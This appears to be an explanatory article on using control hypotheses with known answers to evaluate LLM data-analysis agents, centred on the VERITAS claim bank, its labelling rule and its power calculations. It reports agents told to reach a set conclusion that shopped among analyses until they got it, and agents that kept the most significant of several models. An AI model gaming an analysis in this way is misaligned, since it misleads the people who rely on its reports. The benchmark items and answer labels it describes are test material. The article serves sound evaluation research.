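# Control hypotheses with known answers as a test of AI agents that analyse data

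## What control hypotheses are and why data-analysis agents need them

A control hypothesis is a scientific claim whose correct answer an evaluator already knows. The evaluator presents it as an open question to the method being tested and sees whether the method gives the right answer. Laboratory scientists and drug-safety researchers have long checked their methods this way. In 2025 and 2026, researchers applied the idea to data-analysis agents, which are programs built around a large language model. These agents take a claim in ordinary words and a dataset, write and run an analysis, and report whether the data support the claim.

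### From a claim to a verdict

*VERITAS* (Stoffl, Wiestler and Paetzold, 2026) describes an agent system for medical images and follows one claim through it, that patients with dilated cardiomyopathy have a lower ejection fraction than healthy people. In dilated cardiomyopathy, the heart's main pumping chamber, the left ventricle, stretches and weakens. The ejection fraction is the percentage of the blood in that chamber that one beat pushes out. The dataset contains MRI scans of 150 hearts, including 30 from patients with this disease and 30 from healthy people.

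Three agents, each a language model with an assigned role (lead investigator, imaging specialist, statistician), first discuss whether the dataset can be used to test the claim. If it can't, the run stops. For this claim it can, so they write a plan that specifies the two groups to compare, the chamber to measure, the two moments of the heartbeat at which to measure it, and the statistical test. A separate image model then outlines the left ventricle in the scans of all 60 people. Next, an agent writes a Python script that uses the outlines to calculate volumes and the volumes to calculate one ejection fraction per person, checks for impossible values and runs the test. If the script crashes or its output fails a format check, the agent revises it, with up to eight attempts in a round. Finally, the agents discuss the results and give a verdict of yes, no or inconclusive.

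The patients averaged 18.6% and the healthy group 61.2%, and the verdict was yes. That was correct but already known, since weak pumping is part of what defines the disease. The same workflow would produce an equally tidy table of results for an unsettled claim, and so would a script that picked the wrong patients or subtracted the groups in the wrong order. *CONFIRM* (2026), a study of agents that analyse brain scans, points out that benchmarks for analysis agents typically measure whether the code runs to completion. Code often runs to completion even when its analysis is wrong.

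### The statistics behind a verdict

Suppose an agent receives the claim that night workers have a faster resting pulse than day workers, with data on 30 night workers and 30 day workers. The night workers average 75 beats a minute and the day workers 70, with a standard deviation of 10 in each group.

The null hypothesis is that the two populations do not differ. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one in the data, if the null hypothesis and every other assumption behind the test are true. Here it is about 0.06. The analyst sets a significance level beforehand, by convention 0.05, and counts a p-value at or below it as statistically significant, so this result is not significant. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* (Greenland, Senn and colleagues, 2016) lists 25 ways in which people misread such numbers, and two of them matter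 a good deal for agents. One is to think that a p-value of 0.06 means the null hypothesis has a 6% chance of being true. The other is to think that a p-value above the significance level shows that no difference exists.

The effect size measures how large the difference is. Dividing the five beats by the standard deviation of 10 gives an effect size, called Cohen's d, of 0.5. By convention, a d of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. The p-value depends on the number of people as well as the effect size. With 64 people in each group, the same five-beat difference would give a p-value of about 0.005.

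An analysis can report an effect that doesn't exist (a false positive) or miss one that does (a false negative). When there is no effect, a test at the 0.05 level gives a false positive about 5% of the time. Statistical power is the probability of a significant result if an effect of a stated size exists. With 30 people per group, the power to detect a medium effect is only 0.48, so the pulse study would miss a real difference of that size about half the time. To reach the usual target of 0.80, a study needs 394 people per group for a small effect, 64 for a medium one and 26 for a large one, according to *Impact of Sample Size and Its Estimation in Medical Research* (Gan, 2025). A non-significant result can mean that there is no effect or that the study missed it, and Gan notes that you cannot tell which from the statistics alone.

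These error rates hold only if the analyst chose the test in advance and did not pick among several results. Someone who runs 20 independent tests on data with no effect has a 64% chance of at least one significant result. An agent that keeps trying variants on one dataset has a lower chance because its analyses overlap, but the chance is still well above 5%.

### Why a new conclusion has no answer key

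Fa and Culjak (2026), in *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments*, compare data-analysis agents with agents that write software. A coding agent checks each candidate program against a specification and a set of tests and discards those that fail, so fewer wrong programs remain after each round. A data-analysis agent can revise its work just as quickly by changing the exclusions, models or statistical tests, but it is still using the same measurements. Ruling out an explanation usually takes a new experiment, which the agent cannot run, so more analysis tends to add plausible explanations. Fa and Culjak argue that a significant p-value at the end of this process is misleading because it resembles a passed test.

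They also argue that the human time and expertise an analysis required used to keep the number of claims low enough for peer review to handle. Once an analysis takes almost no effort, claims arrive faster than anyone can verify them, and journals that favour positive findings make the selection worse.

In one demonstration, two agents analysed the same American health survey with opposite instructions. One was told to find that people with more vitamin D in their blood have fewer symptoms of depression, and the other to find no such link. Both had to make choices that an epidemiologist could defend, but they could try another specification if the first didn't give the result they were told to find. The first agent weighted the survey properly, adjusted for a long list of background factors, and reported a significant association (p = 0.0006). The second skipped the weights, adjusted for little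 more than age and sex, and reported no significant association (p = 0.855).

The two agents' conclusions contradict each other, but their measurements are compatible. On a depression scale that runs from 0 to 27, the first agent found scores 0.045 points lower for every 10 units of vitamin D. The second agent's 95% confidence interval, the range of effects compatible with its data at the 0.05 cut-off, ran from 0.050 points lower to 0.060 points higher, so it includes the first agent's estimate. A reader who saw only one conclusion would have no way of knowing that the other contradicted it. The agents had also been told what to find, so the experiment shows how much conclusions can vary under defensible choices, but doesn't estimate how often an agent goes wrong without such instructions.

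Fa and Culjak propose that every agent-assisted claim come with serious attempts to refute it, which agents can now produce as easily as the claim itself. This seems sensible, but it tests one claim at a time and depends on the competence of the agent attempting the refutation. Inspecting an agent's work afterwards has limits too. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Research Agents*, examined 24 research systems and found that 83% release their code but only 38% release the random seeds or execution traces that a reviewer would need to reproduce a run. Even reproducing a run doesn't show that its result is correct, because the same mistake can recur. Observational datasets have no equivalent of the proof checkers that settle whether a mathematical argument holds, so estimating an agent's error rate requires questions whose answers are already known.

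### Where controls come from

Experimental biologists routinely test known cases alongside unknown ones. *Conceptualizing Experimental Controls Using the Potential Outcomes Framework* (Hunter, Koenig and Bind, 2025) gives the example of a search for compounds that stop bacteria from forming biofilm, a protective layer that can make them more resistant to antibiotics. Most of the small wells on the test plate receive a candidate compound. Some receive an antibiotic known to block biofilm completely (the positive control), and others receive no compound. If biofilm grows despite the antibiotic, a candidate's failure on that plate is only weak evidence that the candidate doesn't work. Every candidate will appear to work if no biofilm grows even in the untreated wells.

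Whether a sample is a positive or a negative control depends on what it is used to test. *Characterization using ultra-deep sequencing of the intra-host distribution of the mutations*, a study of antibiotic resistance in the stomach bacterium *H. pylori*, ran a fully sequenced reference strain through the laboratory steps as a positive control and the reagents alone as a negative control. Because the reference strain has no antibiotic resistance, it also served as a negative control for the software analysis.

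Researchers who work from existing records can't leave a well empty as a control, so they add questions with obvious answers. *Causal inference with observational data* describes an association between smoking and suicide, for which a causal path is plausible. It casts doubt on that path by showing that smoking is associated just as strongly with homicide, where a causal path is hard to imagine. In *Long COVID after breakthrough SARS-CoV-2 infection*, the researchers checked that their method found the well-established rise in fatigue after infection. They also checked for links with ingrown toenails and hearing-aid fittings, where they expected none, and compared people who had their flu vaccine on odd and even days of the month.

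*Improving reproducibility by using high-throughput observational studies with empirical calibration* (Schuemie, Ryan and colleagues, 2018), a drug-safety paper, defines "control hypotheses" as "research questions with known answers". The researchers used a single automated procedure to compare 17 depression treatments on 22 outcomes, which makes 5,984 questions, and ran it on four insurance databases. Nobody could check that many answers individually, so they checked the procedure. Agents that analyse data now create a similar situation.

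For this, they chose 52 outcomes that they believed no depression treatment causes, such as ingrown nails. If doctors prescribe one antidepressant mainly to older people, and older people have more ingrown nails, the raw records will show a link between the drug and ingrown nails that a sound method has to remove.

Real positive controls were harder to use, because once doctors know that a drug causes some harm, they take steps to prevent it, and the effect may fade from the records. So Schuemie and colleagues made synthetic ones by adding simulated cases to the data on the 52 outcomes until the rate under one treatment was 1.5, 2 or 4 times the rate under the other. They then used both sets of controls to adjust the uncertainty ranges around their real estimates, which is called empirical calibration.

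*Negative controls and how to use them* (Bots, Schultze and colleagues, 2026) describes two positions among epidemiologists on how closely a control must resemble the question it stands in for. In the stricter view, a control is valid only if it shares the sources of bias that threaten the real question. Schuemie's approach drops that condition and uses the spread of results from many controls to estimate the typical error. The stricter view clearly applies to agents, because their errors can come from any step between reading the claim and wording the verdict. *Phantom Evidence* (2026) similarly requires a negative control to go through the whole analysis procedure, including any rule that selects the result to report. An evaluator who runs a nonsense claim through one fixed test will not catch an agent that tries six models and keeps the best.

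### Five kinds of control

The examples in the table come from the bank of 64 claims that Stoffl and colleagues built to test VERITAS. The right answer for each claim is an evidence label, which the researchers assigned by applying a fixed rule to their own reference analyses, independently of the agents. The same rule turns an agent's statistics into a label that can be compared with the right one.

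| Kind of control | Example of a claim | Right answer | Failure it exposes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive control | Patients with dilated cardiomyopathy have a lower ejection fraction than healthy people | Supported | Missing a real effect, for instance through faulty code |
| Reversed-direction control | Patients with dilated cardiomyopathy have a higher ejection fraction than healthy people | Refuted | Accepting a significant difference without looking at its direction |
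| No-effect control | The number of frames in a heart scan correlates with the patient's weight | Refuted | Reporting an effect where there is none |
| Underpowered control | Among 30 healthy people, weight correlates with ejection fraction | Underpowered | Treating a non-significant result as disproof |
| Untestable item | Patients with dilated cardiomyopathy have higher blood pressure than healthy people | Invalid (the dataset has no blood-pressure readings) | Inventing the missing data or substituting another measurement |

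An evaluator needs the mixture because an agent can do well on any one row by always giving the same answer. Always answering yes would get every positive control right, and always answering no would get every reversed-direction and no-effect control right. The first two rows use the same scans and the same test, so a script that is correct for one is correct for the other, and only the interpretation of the result differs.

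The no-effect and underpowered examples differ in how likely the data are to reveal a real effect. The frame-count claim draws on all 150 people, which gives a power of 0.96 to detect a moderate correlation of 0.3, so a non-significant result is some evidence against a correlation of that size. With 30 people, as in the underpowered example, the power for the same correlation is 0.36. No-effect controls have already revealed elementary mistakes by agents. In *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science* (2026), most of the yes answers on data without an effect came from agents that misread high p-values as significant or relied on the most significant of several models.

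"Negative control" has several meanings in this literature. To epidemiologists such as Bots and colleagues, it means a variable with no causal link to the exposure or outcome under study, so the right finding is no effect. Stoffl and colleagues use it mainly for reversed-direction claims, where a real effect exists but points the other way, and they list claims with no effect behind them separately. However, one of their twelve negative controls, that age correlates with tumour volume in patients with glioblastoma (an aggressive brain cancer), is a claim for which they expect no relationship. The 150 negative controls in *CONFIRM* are claims with a deliberate flaw in the method, which the agent should withhold. Hunter and colleagues avoid the words "positive" and "negative", partly because of such conflicts. It is safer to call each control "reversed-direction" or "no-effect", and to use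 "negative control" only for the two together. A VERITAS score on "negative controls" mostly reflects how the system handles effects that run opposite to the claim, so it should not be read as a false-positive rate.

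## Building a set of hypotheses with known answers

Each of the 64 claims in the VERITAS bank has an intended role, such as a true effect that the agent should find. Stoffl and colleagues calculated a reference label for each claim, and the label usually fits the intended role.

### Two datasets and six tiers

Half of the claims are about the heart scans from the ejection-fraction example. That dataset, ACDC (the Automated Cardiac Diagnosis Challenge), has 150 people in five groups of 30: healthy people, and patients with dilated cardiomyopathy, hypertrophic cardiomyopathy (an abnormally thick heart muscle), damage from a heart attack, or an abnormal right ventricle. Experts outlined both ventricles and the heart muscle by hand, at the moments when the heart is fullest and emptiest. Apart from the scans, the dataset has little more than height, weight and scan timing.

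The other half are about brain tumours. The UCSF-PDGM dataset covers 501 people with a diffuse glioma, a tumour that spreads into the surrounding brain. Doctors scanned them before surgery. The dataset lists 396 tumours of grade 4 (the most aggressive), 43 of grade 3 and 56 of grade 2. Its patient records are much more detailed than ACDC's, with age, sex, survival, the extent of surgery and several genetic markers.

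Stoffl and colleagues sorted the claims into six tiers by what an agent has to do to test them.

| Tier | What the claim requires | Heart claims | Brain claims | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | Noticing that the data are missing | 3 | 2 | Gliomas with an IDH mutation are more often in the frontal lobe |
| L1 | Patient records only | 3 | 6 | Taller people weigh more |
| L2 | One measurement from the scans | 18 | 5 | Grade 4 tumours are larger than grade 2 tumours |
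| L3 | A ratio or other quantity built from several measurements | 3 | 3 | Hypertrophic hearts have more muscle for their cavity volume than dilated hearts |
| L4 | Scans and patient records together | 5 | 11 | Taller people have larger left ventricles |
| L5 | A model with several variables | 0 | 5 | Patients whose tumours have a methylated MGMT gene live longer, after adjusting for age and extent of surgery |

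Most of the difficult statistics is in the brain half of the set. More than half of the heart claims compare two groups of 30 people on a single measurement, and none needs a survival analysis because ACDC has no survival times.

The bank has 37 positive controls, such as the claim that grade 4 tumours have a larger core of dead tissue than grade 2 tumours. It also has 12 reversed-direction controls. A typical one claims that grade 2 tumours contain more enhancing tissue (the part that lights up after an injection of contrast dye) than grade 4 tumours, when the opposite is true. One of the 12, about age and tumour volume, belongs with the no-effect claims instead.

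Four claims are meant to describe effects that do not exist. Two of these concern scan settings, and one is that the frame in which the heart is fullest comes later in heavier people. Stoffl and colleagues call the other two nonsense controls. One of those is that men with glioblastoma are older than women with it. The six underpowered controls include a comparison of 10 grade 2 tumours without an IDH mutation with 46 that have one. The last five claims are untestable. For example, nobody outlined the left atrium, so the claim that it is larger in patients with hypertrophic cardiomyopathy cannot be checked.

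Whether a claim is untestable sometimes depends on the tools as well as the dataset. Stoffl and colleagues mark one claim about brain tumours as untestable because it needs a measure of how freely water moves through the tumour, and the interface they give the agents doesn't provide that type of scan.

### From expert outlines to a reference label

For the testable claims, the reference answer comes from six steps:

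1. Load the reference outlines. For the hearts these are the experts' own, and for the tumours they follow the conventions of BraTS, a long-running competition in outlining brain tumours.
2. Calculate the measurement in the claim, using the same functions for volume, mass and ejection fraction that the agents can use.
3. Run a fixed test for that type of claim. Differences between groups get a Mann–Whitney U test and correlations a Spearman test, both of which work on ranks instead of raw values. Survival claims get a log-rank test or a Cox model, which can handle patients who were still alive at last contact. The remaining claim with adjustment gets a linear regression.
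4. Record the group sizes, the effect size with its 95% confidence interval, the p-value, and the group means and medians.
5. Look up the claim's smallest effect size of interest (SESOI), the smallest effect that would matter, and calculate the power to detect it.
6. Apply the fixed rule that turns these numbers into a label.

For the groups of 10 and 46 grade 2 tumours, the smallest effect size of interest (SESOI) is a Cohen's d of 0.8, a large effect. The power to detect it is 0.61. Under the rule, a non-significant result counts as a refutation only if the power is at least 0.80, so the label is "underpowered".

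A domain expert also validated the reference statistics. The last step requires no judgement, but the earlier ones do, since somebody had to choose the population, the measurement and the test, and an agent may choose differently. In the ejection-fraction example, the agent used a t-test on outlines drawn by an image model, while the reference analysis used a Mann–Whitney test on the experts' outlines. The gap between the groups was so wide that these differences didn't affect the result. *PULSE* (2025), a separate project on heart scans, calculated a mean ejection fraction of 60.3% for the healthy group from the expert outlines, and the VERITAS agent got 61.2%. A mistake in the volume function that the agent and the reference analysis share would be harder to notice, because it would affect both.

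Other choices can reverse the label. One positive control is the claim that tumours without an IDH mutation have more enhancing tissue than tumours with one. This is among the strongest effects in the bank in the reference analysis. If you pick one tumour of each type at random, the one without the mutation has more enhancing tissue about 85% of the time. But in several runs, agents adjusted for tumour grade, and the difference disappeared (p = 0.59). Stoffl and colleagues count this as an error. Tumours without the mutation are mostly grade 4, and grade 4 tumours enhance the most, so adjusting for grade removes part of the effect the claim describes.

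That is a fair reading of a claim that is only about which group has more. But another claim in the bank is that tumours without the mutation have a higher enhancing fraction "after grade adjustment", so testing it correctly requires adjusting for grade. An agent has to work out from the wording which analysis the answer key is based on.

### Where the data disagreed with the plan

Stoffl and colleagues also published a list of results for each claim. Counting the reference labels on that list gives the following.

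| Intended role | Supported | Refuted | Underpowered | Invalid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive control (37) | 33 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Reversed-direction control (12) | 0 | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| No-effect or nonsense control (4) | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Underpowered control (6) | 1 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Untestable item (5) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 |

An agent that always answered yes would therefore be right on 34 of the 59 testable claims, or 58%.

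Four positive controls failed. One of them (cardiac_19) was the hypothesis that the left ventricle, when full, is smaller in patients with hypertrophic cardiomyopathy than in healthy people. You would expect this from a thickened wall, but the hypothesis came out refuted, although the matching one about the emptied ventricle came out supported.

Another failure (glioma_12) is the hypothesis that glioblastoma patients with more than 10 millilitres of enhancing tumour die sooner. A second version in the bank, which uses the volume itself instead of a cut-off, is supported. The cut-off discards information by treating a tumour of 11 millilitres like one of 60. Presumably that is why the effect disappeared, although 10 may also just be a bad cut-off. Either way, "refuted" here applies to this way of testing the idea, and a reader could easily mistake it for a finding about tumours. Stoffl and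 colleagues describe a third failure (glioma_24), the hypothesis that a larger share of dead tissue goes with worse survival, as "expected but borderline".

The last (glioma_21) belongs to a set of three claims about the parts of a tumour. The bank includes claims that grade 4 tumours have more enhancing tissue, more dead tissue and more surrounding swelling than grade 2 tumours, and all three are supported. The set containing glioma_21 claims that each part's share of the tumour is also higher in grade 4. Under the BraTS conventions, the three parts make up the whole tumour, so their average shares cannot all be higher in one group. At least one of these positive controls was therefore almost bound to fail, whatever the biology, and the claim about swelling is the one refuted.

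For the share of dead tissue (glioma_20), the answer key gives "supported" in the list of results but "refuted" in the description of the bank.

The mismatch in the other direction is glioma_14, which says that grade 4 patients with an IDH mutation live longer than those without. Only 28 of the 395 patients have the mutation, and the power to detect a death rate 1.5 times as high in one group is 0.72, so the claim went into the bank as an underpowered control, but it is listed as supported. A sample too small for a modest effect can still reveal a large one, so the group sizes alone are not enough to label a claim "underpowered".

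The totals don't match either. The list has 34 supported claims, while a summary elsewhere in the paper has 32. The summary assumes the same SESOI for every claim, which can change "refuted" to "underpowered" but doesn't affect "supported", so it can't explain the difference. Most likely, glioma_20 should be listed as refuted and glioma_14 as underpowered, which would bring the total to 32. Stoffl and colleagues don't confirm this, but they do discuss glioma_14 as a case that needs the underpowered label. Correcting both entries would make little difference to the results. The version of VERITAS that runs on GPT-5.2 mostly labelled glioma_14 "supported" and glioma_20 "refuted", so it would lose one correct answer and gain another.

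### Where a known answer can come from

The intended roles in the bank come from established medical knowledge, which has the advantage of not depending on the dataset. This knowledge is most secure where a claim is close to a definition. *Explainable cardiac pathology classification on cine MRI with motion characterization* (2018) lists the criteria for the ACDC groups. For example, patients with dilated cardiomyopathy have an ejection fraction below 40% and a left ventricular volume above 100 millilitres per square metre of body surface, and patients with hypertrophic cardiomyopathy have more than 110 grams of heart muscle per square metre. The actual measurements follow these limits only roughly.

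At least ten of the bank's sixteen supported heart claims compare groups on one of these criteria, or on something calculated from them, so the gaps between groups are very large. By the figures in *PULSE*, the heart-attack group's average ejection fraction is 31.0%, more than four standard deviations below the healthy average. The labels of such claims are not in doubt, but the claims are very easy, and someone who knew the definitions could answer them without opening the data.

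It is harder to know that an effect does not exist. OHDSI's *Method Validity*, a guide from a network of health-data researchers, warns that it is sometimes far from obvious whether a drug causes an outcome. *Performance of the Self‐Controlled Case Series With Active Comparators* accepts an outcome as a negative control for a drug if it is not listed as an expected side effect of any drug in the same class. This rule is practical, but it assumes that a drug does not cause an outcome that isn't listed, and the paper acknowledges that knowledge of side effects keeps changing.

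Errors in the control set can change a study's results. In *Empirical-Null Calibration Challenges Comparative CNS Safety Signals for Androgen-Receptor Pathway Inhibitors*, İnkaya and Güngör (2026) studied reports of side effects from four prostate-cancer drugs, and needed events that none of the drugs causes. Five of the first twelve events they chose were already listed as side effects on the drugs' labels. Calibrating with this faulty set removed all 22 apparent warning signals in the data. When they rebuilt the set with 18 events, five signals remained after calibration.

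The two nonsense controls in the VERITAS bank have a milder form of this problem. One is that men with glioblastoma are older than women with it, which Stoffl and colleagues see no biological reason to expect. But *Sex Differences in Glioblastoma* (Tavelin and Malmström, 2022) found that women were significantly older at surgery in a Swedish registry of 5,243 patients. The other control is that men survive longer. *Prognostic and predictive determinants in high-grade gliomas*, a review, cites several studies in which women survive longer. *Sex Differences in Time to Treat and Outcomes for Gliomas*, which uses a large American cancer database, found no significant difference in glioblastoma (p = 0.12).

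"Refuted" is still the right label for both claims if women are older and survive at least as long. But an evaluator who counts significant p-values on these claims as false alarms could be mistaken, because an agent that finds women to be older may have found a real difference. This mistake is less likely with the claims about scan settings.

Stoffl and colleagues grade against a reference analysis of the same data, which avoids arguments about what the field knows. The analysis establishes what one stated test finds in these patients, and anyone with the data can repeat it. But it can't establish that another competent analyst would get the same label. *CONFIRM* cites evidence that independent teams often reach different conclusions from the same brain scans. İnkaya and Güngör also got different results when they estimated the spread of their 18 controls in two defensible ways. After correcting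 for the number of tests, they found that none of the 32 drug–event pairs were significant with one estimate and six were with the other. If either analysis had been the answer key, an agent that chose the other would have failed.

Published findings could in principle supply many more answers, but their coverage is limited. In *CONFIRM*, 317 claims about real brain-scan data needed a label from the literature. Two language models each assessed a fixed set of published evidence on every claim, a third cast the deciding vote, and neuroimaging experts finalised the labels. This process yielded direct evidence for only 96 claims, and the labels for 49 of those are provisional because the models agreed less well on them.

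A published label means that an earlier study found the effect in its own data. That finding may be wrong, or it may be right but not show up in a different group of patients on a different scanner. *CONFIRM*'s own system supported at most 61% of the claims that the literature supports. Many of the others probably failed because the system's checks are strict, but some may be claims that the available scans don't support, and the percentage doesn't distinguish between the two.

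Evaluators can avoid all of this by creating the answer themselves. If they randomly shuffle the diagnoses among the patients, any link between diagnosis and brain volume is due to chance, whatever the field believes. At the usual threshold, a sound statistical test will still give a false positive on about 5% of shuffled datasets. An agent that reports a significant result on one of them may have done nothing wrong, so a fair evaluation needs many shuffled datasets.

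Shuffling can also destroy more than the evaluator intended. *LLM GerryMandering* (2026) tests statistical methods that audit language models by looking for combinations of personal traits that change a model's answers by more than the separate traits would. Shuffling the answers would remove the effects of the separate traits too, making the test unrealistically simple. So the researchers estimate those separate effects, then shuffle only the residuals (the part of the answers those effects don't explain) or flip their signs at random.

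They then plant effects in some datasets by shifting the answers for a few chosen combinations by a known amount. They plant nothing in the others, so any effect an agent reports there is a false alarm. Statisticians call this a plasmode approach, which keeps the structure of real data and adds a known truth. Fully simulated data give even more control, but they may lack the missing values, odd distributions and interrelated variables that cause agents to make mistakes, so a good score on them may not carry over to real data.

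An evaluator who plants an effect must also decide how small it can be before "yes" stops being the right answer. *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science* includes a version of its datasets in which one variable explains 1% of the variation in the outcome, a correlation of 0.1. Agents leaned further towards "yes" on this version than on pure noise, and in a sense they were right, because the effect is real. But in the VERITAS bank, the smallest effect size of interest (SESOI) for correlations is usually 0.3, and by that standard a correlation of 0.1 is too small to matter.

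### The field's belief or the dataset

Stoffl and colleagues considered it necessary to calculate the labels from the data so that grading could be mechanical. They acknowledged that such labels may reflect the particular dataset instead of the wider population. Calculating the labels this way still seems right for testing an agent whose job is to report whether the data support a claim. If the answer key followed the textbooks, an agent could score well while ignoring the data, and one that correctly reported a result contradicting the textbooks would lose marks.

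The drawback is that the answer key sometimes contradicts what a cardiologist would say. A sensible human analyst might look at cardiac_19 and conclude that the difference probably exists even though these 60 people don't show it. That may well be the best answer available, but a one-word verdict can't express it. The problem is limited in this bank, because the intended role and calculated label disagree on only five of the 59 testable claims. Changing glioma_14 to "underpowered" and glioma_20 to "refuted" would remove one disagreement and add another, leaving the total at five.

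Those few disagreements are useful because an agent that relies on medical knowledge should answer differently there from one that relies on the data. On the four positive controls that came out refuted, neither version of VERITAS (one runs on GPT-5.2, the other on smaller open models) gave yes as its most common verdict. That is mildly reassuring, but on the claim about dead tissue and survival, most runs of both versions failed to produce valid statistics. The GPT-5.2 version's most common verdict on that claim was still no, which was correct but can't have come from a proper test.

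Four claims are too few to measure how often an agent answers from prior belief instead of the data. An evaluator can create more by shuffling a dataset that shows a well-known effect, so that the data no longer support the textbook answer.

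## Turning a statistical result into a label

Stoffl and colleagues use the same fixed rule to label their reference statistics and the agents' statistics, and they count a run as correct on the evidence if the two labels match. Working through this simple rule by hand shows that it can label a hypothesis "refuted" on much weaker evidence than the word suggests.

### The four labels

The rule uses the p-value, the direction of the effect, the number of cases and the smallest effect size of interest (SESOI).

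| Label | Condition |
|---|---|
| Supported | p is below 0.05 and the effect is in the claimed direction |
| Refuted | Either p is below 0.05 and the effect is in the opposite direction, or p is 0.05 or more and the power to detect the SESOI is at least 0.80 |
| Underpowered | p is 0.05 or more and the power is below 0.80 |
| Invalid | The claim is untestable, or the analysis failed |

In the ejection-fraction example, the p-value was about 7 × 10⁻²⁹, so statistical power does not affect the label of either the claim or its reverse. For comparisons between groups, the evaluator takes the direction from the group means, because the sign of an effect size depends on convention in some rank tests.

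The label "refuted" covers two situations. The data may show the opposite of the claim, as they do for the reversed-direction control about ejection fraction. Or they may show no significant effect in a sample large enough that the test would probably have detected a real one, which is the result an evaluator expects from a no-effect control. A significant opposite effect is usually much stronger evidence against a claim.

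"Invalid" also covers several different outcomes. A run gets this label if the agents decide that the data are missing and stop, or if their script never produces usable statistics. Automatic checks can also assign it, for example when a p-value lies outside the range from 0 to 1 or a confidence interval doesn't contain its own effect size. On an untestable item, "invalid" is the right answer, so a run that crashed could get the same label as one in which the agents noticed the problem. Stoffl and colleagues avoid this confusion, probably on purpose, by reporting early stops separately from crashes.

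The "underpowered" label is meant to stop an agent from getting credit for treating every non-significant result as a refutation. It also makes the test slightly harder. When Stoffl and colleagues rescored their runs with the underpowered claims in the answer key changed to "refuted", accuracy on the evidence rose by 3.6 percentage points for the version of VERITAS that runs on open models and by 1.7 points for the version that runs on GPT-5.2.

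One published result doesn't fit the rule. In 100 repeat runs of the ejection-fraction claim on the open models, five were labelled "underpowered" instead of "supported". Stoffl and colleagues attribute this to small differences in the power estimates. But power is irrelevant once a result is significant, and the p-values in the successful runs were tiny. Only 95 of the 100 runs succeeded, so the five "underpowered" labels may have come from the five failed runs, which should have been labelled "invalid".

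### The agents' own verdict

The agents give their verdict without seeing the evaluator's label. A verdict of yes matches "supported", no matches "refuted" and inconclusive matches "underpowered". Comparing the verdict with the label shows whether the agents' conclusion follows from their own statistics.

The verdict is less independent than this suggests, because the instructions for the discussion contain nearly the same rule. Under those instructions, the agents should answer yes if p is below 0.05 and the effect is in the claimed direction, inconclusive if the result is non-significant and the power they calculated during planning was below 0.80, and no otherwise. A correct verdict on a small sample therefore partly reflects an agent's ability to follow instructions, and an agent without those instructions might do worse.

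The agents and the evaluator also calculate power differently. During planning, the agents assume a medium effect for every claim, a Cohen's d of 0.5 or a correlation of 0.3. The evaluator uses the claim's own SESOI and the number of cases the script analysed. For the heart comparisons, with 30 people in each group, the SESOI is a d of 0.8, so the agents calculate a power of 0.48 and the evaluator 0.86. If the result is non-significant, an agent following its instructions would answer "inconclusive", while the label is "refuted".

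This seems to have happened with cardiac_19, the claim that the full left ventricle is smaller in patients with hypertrophic cardiomyopathy. The most common label was "refuted" for both versions of VERITAS, which matches the answer key, but the most common verdict was inconclusive. Under the matching above, that verdict is wrong, although the agents apparently followed their instructions.

### Calculating the power

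For a comparison of two groups, the calculation starts with the signal that the test would be looking for if the true effect were exactly the SESOI:

λ = d₀ × √(n₁n₂ / (n₁ + n₂))

Here d₀ is the SESOI in standard deviations, and n₁ and n₂ are the group sizes. The test statistic t is the observed difference divided by its standard error, which measures how much the difference would typically vary from sample to sample. If the true effect is d₀, t will land somewhere around λ. The result is significant if t is beyond a critical value in either direction, which is about 2 for samples of this size. Power is the probability of that happening:

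power = P(|T| > critical value), where T follows a noncentral t-distribution with n₁ + n₂ − 2 degrees of freedom and noncentrality λ

The noncentral t-distribution describes how t varies when there is a real effect. Subtracting the critical value from λ and looking up the result in a table of the normal distribution gives a rough estimate of the power. If λ equals the critical value, the power is about one half.

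For a correlation, the evaluator first converts the SESOI r₀ to a scale on which its sampling error is nearly normal (Fisher's z):

λ = arctanh(r₀) × √(n − 3)

power = Φ(λ − 1.96) + Φ(−λ − 1.96)

Φ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below the number in brackets. The second term covers significant results in the wrong direction and is almost zero in all the cases below.

| Claim | Cases | SESOI | λ | Critical value | Power |
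|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two heart groups, medium effect | 30 and 30 | d = 0.5 | 1.94 | 2.00 | 0.48 |
| Two heart groups, large effect | 30 and 30 | d = 0.8 | 3.10 | 2.00 | 0.86 |
| Gliomas with and without a 1p/19q codeletion | 13 and 86 | d = 0.5 | 1.68 | 1.98 | 0.38 |
| Weight and ejection fraction, healthy people | 30 | r = 0.3 | 1.61 | 1.96 | 0.36 |
| Weight and ejection fraction, two groups together | 60 | r = 0.3 | 2.34 | 1.96 | 0.65 |
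| Number of frames and weight, everyone | 150 | r = 0.3 | 3.75 | 1.96 | 0.96 |

The glioma comparison (glioma_31) has 99 patients, more than the heart comparisons, but the lowest power of the group comparisons. Only 13 of the tumours have a codeletion, which is the loss of parts of chromosomes 1 and 19. If the 99 patients were split evenly, the power would be about 0.69. With only 13 tumours in one group, it can't exceed about 0.44, however many tumours without the codeletion an agent adds to the other group. An agent that looks only at the total sample size will therefore misjudge this claim.

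These formulas are approximate for the bank because they assume a t-test or an ordinary correlation, while the reference analyses use rank tests. The difference is small when the data are roughly normal.

The formula for survival claims is harder to reconcile with the published figures. It calculates λ by multiplying the logarithm of the SESOI, here a ratio of death rates, by the square root of the product of the number of deaths and the two groups' shares of the patients. In glioma_14, 28 of 395 patients have an IDH mutation, and 228 patients died. For a ratio of 1.5, this gives λ = 1.57 and a power of about 0.35, but the bank lists 0.72. Both values are below 0.80, so a non-significant result would count as underpowered either way.

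### How the SESOI moves the labels

Stoffl and colleagues define three SESOI profiles: strict, standard and loose. Each claim in the bank has one of these profiles. To see how much the choice matters, they also calculated the labels using a single profile for all 64 claims.

| Profile | Group difference (d) | Correlation (r) | Supported | Refuted | Underpowered | Invalid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
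| Strict | 0.2 | 0.2 | 32 | 14 | 13 | 5 |
| Standard | 0.5 | 0.3 | 32 | 19 | 8 | 5 |
| Loose | 0.8 | 0.4 | 32 | 23 | 4 | 5 |

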